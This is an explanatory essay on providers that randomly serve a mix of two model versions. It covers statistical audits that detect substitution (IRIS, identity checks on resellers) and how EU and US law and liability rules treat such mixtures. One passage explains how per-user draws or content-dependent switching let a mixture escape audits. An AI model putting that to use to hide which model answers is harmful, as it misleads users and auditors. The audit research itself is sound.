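With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection to a model). When a second model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The previous release of the advertised model was the hardest to detect. From one provider, the detection rate was 33% for short answers and 69% for long ones, and doubling the number of requests raised these rates to 62% and 93%. But for long answers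 from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when the older release wrote a quarter of them. Two checkpoints from one training run are probably more alike than two releases, so this test could easily miss the A/B mixture. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so most auditors can't use it on closed models.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, do not need the weights. Their method, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings, which each model produces with its own biases, and compares the answers with samples from a trusted source. It can also estimate the second model's share of the traffic. If the advertised model gives an untypical answer with probability a and the second model does so with probability q, and a fraction f of the answers are untypical, the second model's share is

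ε = (f − a)/(q − a)

With a = 2%, q = 52% and f = 14.5%, the share is 25%, as in the A/B mixture.

In tests with 80 queries and a 30% share, IRIS detected the second model 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, including close relatives, because they were too hard to tell apart. Halving the share roughly doubles the number of queries needed when two models are easy to distinguish, and quadruples it when they are hard to distinguish.

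Older tests can miss small shares. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a method that needs one call per prompt, but in Mei and colleagues' comparison, an adapted version had essentially no chance of detecting a 10% share with 200 requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists random mixing among the ways a dishonest provider could hide a substitution.

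These audits work best if every request gets its own draw. If the company draws once per user, an auditor with one account gets A either every time or never, and even with ten accounts there is about a 6% chance that none of them gets A. An auditor who sends only harmless prompts will also miss a switch that depends on dangerous content.

A detected difference does not prove that a second model was involved. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same open model, because they had compressed it differently or used different software. As with safety classifiers, false alarms also make up a larger share of detections when the target is rare. If one provider in 20 cheated and the test caught every cheat, a 6.9% false-alarm rate would still mean that more than half of the accused providers were honest.

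In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 45.83% failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it, and that an endpoint that passes today may use a different model tomorrow.

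### Whether the law applies to the model, the version or the system

The main laws on advanced AI require companies to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents. They set no numerical limit on harmful responses, so a mixture does not have to keep its average rate of such responses below a legal threshold. The middle column of the table summarizes the laws, and the last column contains inferences about how they apply to mixtures, which they do not mention.

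| Rules | What the duties apply to | Could an average over models be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model, throughout its life | Probably not by itself |
| EU code of practice | Each model, including differences between its versions | Not for the report on the model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The whole system | Possibly |
| California's SB 53 | Each new or substantially modified frontier model | Only if the company's own published framework uses one |
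| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as SB 53 | Largely the same as SB 53 |

The AI Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The EU's AI Office was to begin enforcing the duties on providers of general-purpose models a few days later, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run counts as the same model. A and B would therefore be two versions of one model, and the provider could not assess B and ignore A.

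The code of practice is voluntary but more specific. For each model, companies that sign it must send the AI Office a report describing the versions they offer, including differences in risks and safeguards. A report that gave only the mixture's 1% average would leave out such a difference. Signatories also promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. An average could inform that judgement, but it is a poor measure of risks such as help with weapons, because a persistent user can keep asking until A answers.

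The case for judging a mixture by its average harm rate is strongest under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, because these rules apply to the system and a mixture is arguably one system. But Article 15 also requires these systems to perform consistently, which a provider would have trouble showing if the harm rate jumps between zero and 4%. Article 12 requires automatic logs. The Omnibus postponed these rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

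SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law gives no numerical test for "substantially modified", so the company would have to judge whether A and B differ enough to need separate reports. The framework matters more, because if the company has promised in it that every deployed model will stay within a limit, serving A breaks that promise. SB 53 does not forbid a framework that limits an average instead, but the company would have to publish it and could not mislead the public about the risk.

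The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because the ban would have applied to each model, it would have been the hardest of these rules to satisfy with an average across models. Later amendments replaced it with disclosure duties similar to California's, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

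The dangerous medical answer would fall largely outside both state laws. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One patient's claim would depend on older laws about explanations, negligence and defective products.

### Explaining a decision that depended on chance

Automated decisions about people often create a legal right to an explanation, though most chatbot answers do not. Under the EU's data protection law, a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. A phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied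 to her data. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems. In the US, lenders must give the specific main reasons for refusing credit.

Suppose a lender chooses at random between two models, one that would approve an applicant and one that would refuse, and the draw selects the second. The lender could truthfully say that the applicant's income was too low for the model used. None of these rules specifies whether the lender must also mention the random draw, but the EU court's emphasis on the procedure actually applied suggests that an explanation without it would be incomplete. To give a full explanation, the lender would need to have recorded the draw and run both models on the application.

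### Fault and defect

The hospitalized user could argue that the company was negligent. Some US courts ask whether the burden of taking a precaution would have been smaller than the harm it would have prevented on average. Here the precaution is serving B, and its burden is the lost helpfulness. By the earlier calculation, that burden is smaller than the harm prevented if one harmful response is as bad as losing more than 10 units of helpfulness. In that case serving A was negligent, and randomizing is no defence, because the company should have served B every time, including to this user. Meeting its own average limit may show that the company took some care, but not that the limit was reasonable.

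The training log could also be used as evidence against the company. The multiplier settled near 10, which means the company's system weighted one harmful response as heavily as 10 units of helpfulness. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California court upheld punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank and criticized the company for weighing human lives against profits. A lawyer could argue that the multiplier reflects a similar trade-off. The company would reply that every useful product involves some risk and that measuring the trade-off is more responsible than ignoring it. That reply is reasonable when the risk is unavoidable, but weaker if the company already had a safer model running on its servers.

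The user must also show that A's involvement made a difference. Suppose investigators put the question to each checkpoint 100 times, and A gives the dangerous answer 40 times and B ten times. Because the draw was random, the probability that B would have avoided the harm is at least

(40 − 10)/40 = 75%

If the counts were 15 and 10, this minimum would be only 33%, and the user might not be able to show that the choice of A was more likely than not the cause.

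Product liability does not require proof of carelessness. The EU's new directive covers software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026, and treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The company would argue that the product is the whole service, with a harm rate of 1%, while the user would argue that it is the version that answered, with a rate of 4%. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the Court of Justice held that each device in a group with a potential defect can count as defective without proof that it would have failed. That supports the user, because A's answers form a group with a known, higher risk. But the court stressed how much patients depend on pacemakers, and few people depend on a chatbot that heavily.

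A medical answer raises a further difficulty because EU product liability does not generally cover information. In 2021 the same court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. There is no settled rule on whether A's answer would be treated the same way. A company could argue that the answer is like the column, while the user would argue that the defect lies in the software that produced it, which the new directive does cover.

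Poor records would hurt the company in such a case. Under the new directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not, the court presumes the product was defective.

### Fleet averages and single tablets

Regulators accept averages in some fields. The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars a manufacturer sells in a year. If a quarter of them emit 200 grams per kilometre and the rest emit 60, the average is 95, and only that average has to meet the limit. A manufacturer can therefore sell a car that emits far more than the limit if it sells enough cars that emit less.

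Drug regulators do not accept this reasoning for the dose in a tablet. Under the US Pharmacopeia's standard test, a laboratory measures the drug content of ten tablets separately, as a percentage of the amount on the label, and calculates

|M − average| + 2.4 × standard deviation

where M is a target close to 100%. The result must be at most 15. If it is higher, the laboratory tests 20 more tablets under a slightly different formula, and no tablet may differ from the target by more than 25%. A batch that copied the A/B mixture would have four times the labelled dose in a quarter of its tablets and none in the rest. Its average would be perfect, but its result would typically be over 400.

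The difference is who suffers the harm. Carbon dioxide from every car mixes in the same atmosphere, so a cleaner car makes up for a dirtier one. A patient who swallows four doses at once gets no benefit from the three patients who swallowed none. The dangerous medical answer is like the tablet, because B's safe answers to other people do not help the user in hospital. If a chatbot's harm were a small increase in total spam, it would be more like the carbon dioxide.

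Some harms, such as smog-forming exhaust gases, spread across a city but also affect people near the road. Regulators can limit both the average and the individual unit for such harms. For 2025 cars, the US Tier 3 rules limited a manufacturer's average emissions of these gases to 30 milligrams per mile, and no single model could be certified above 160.
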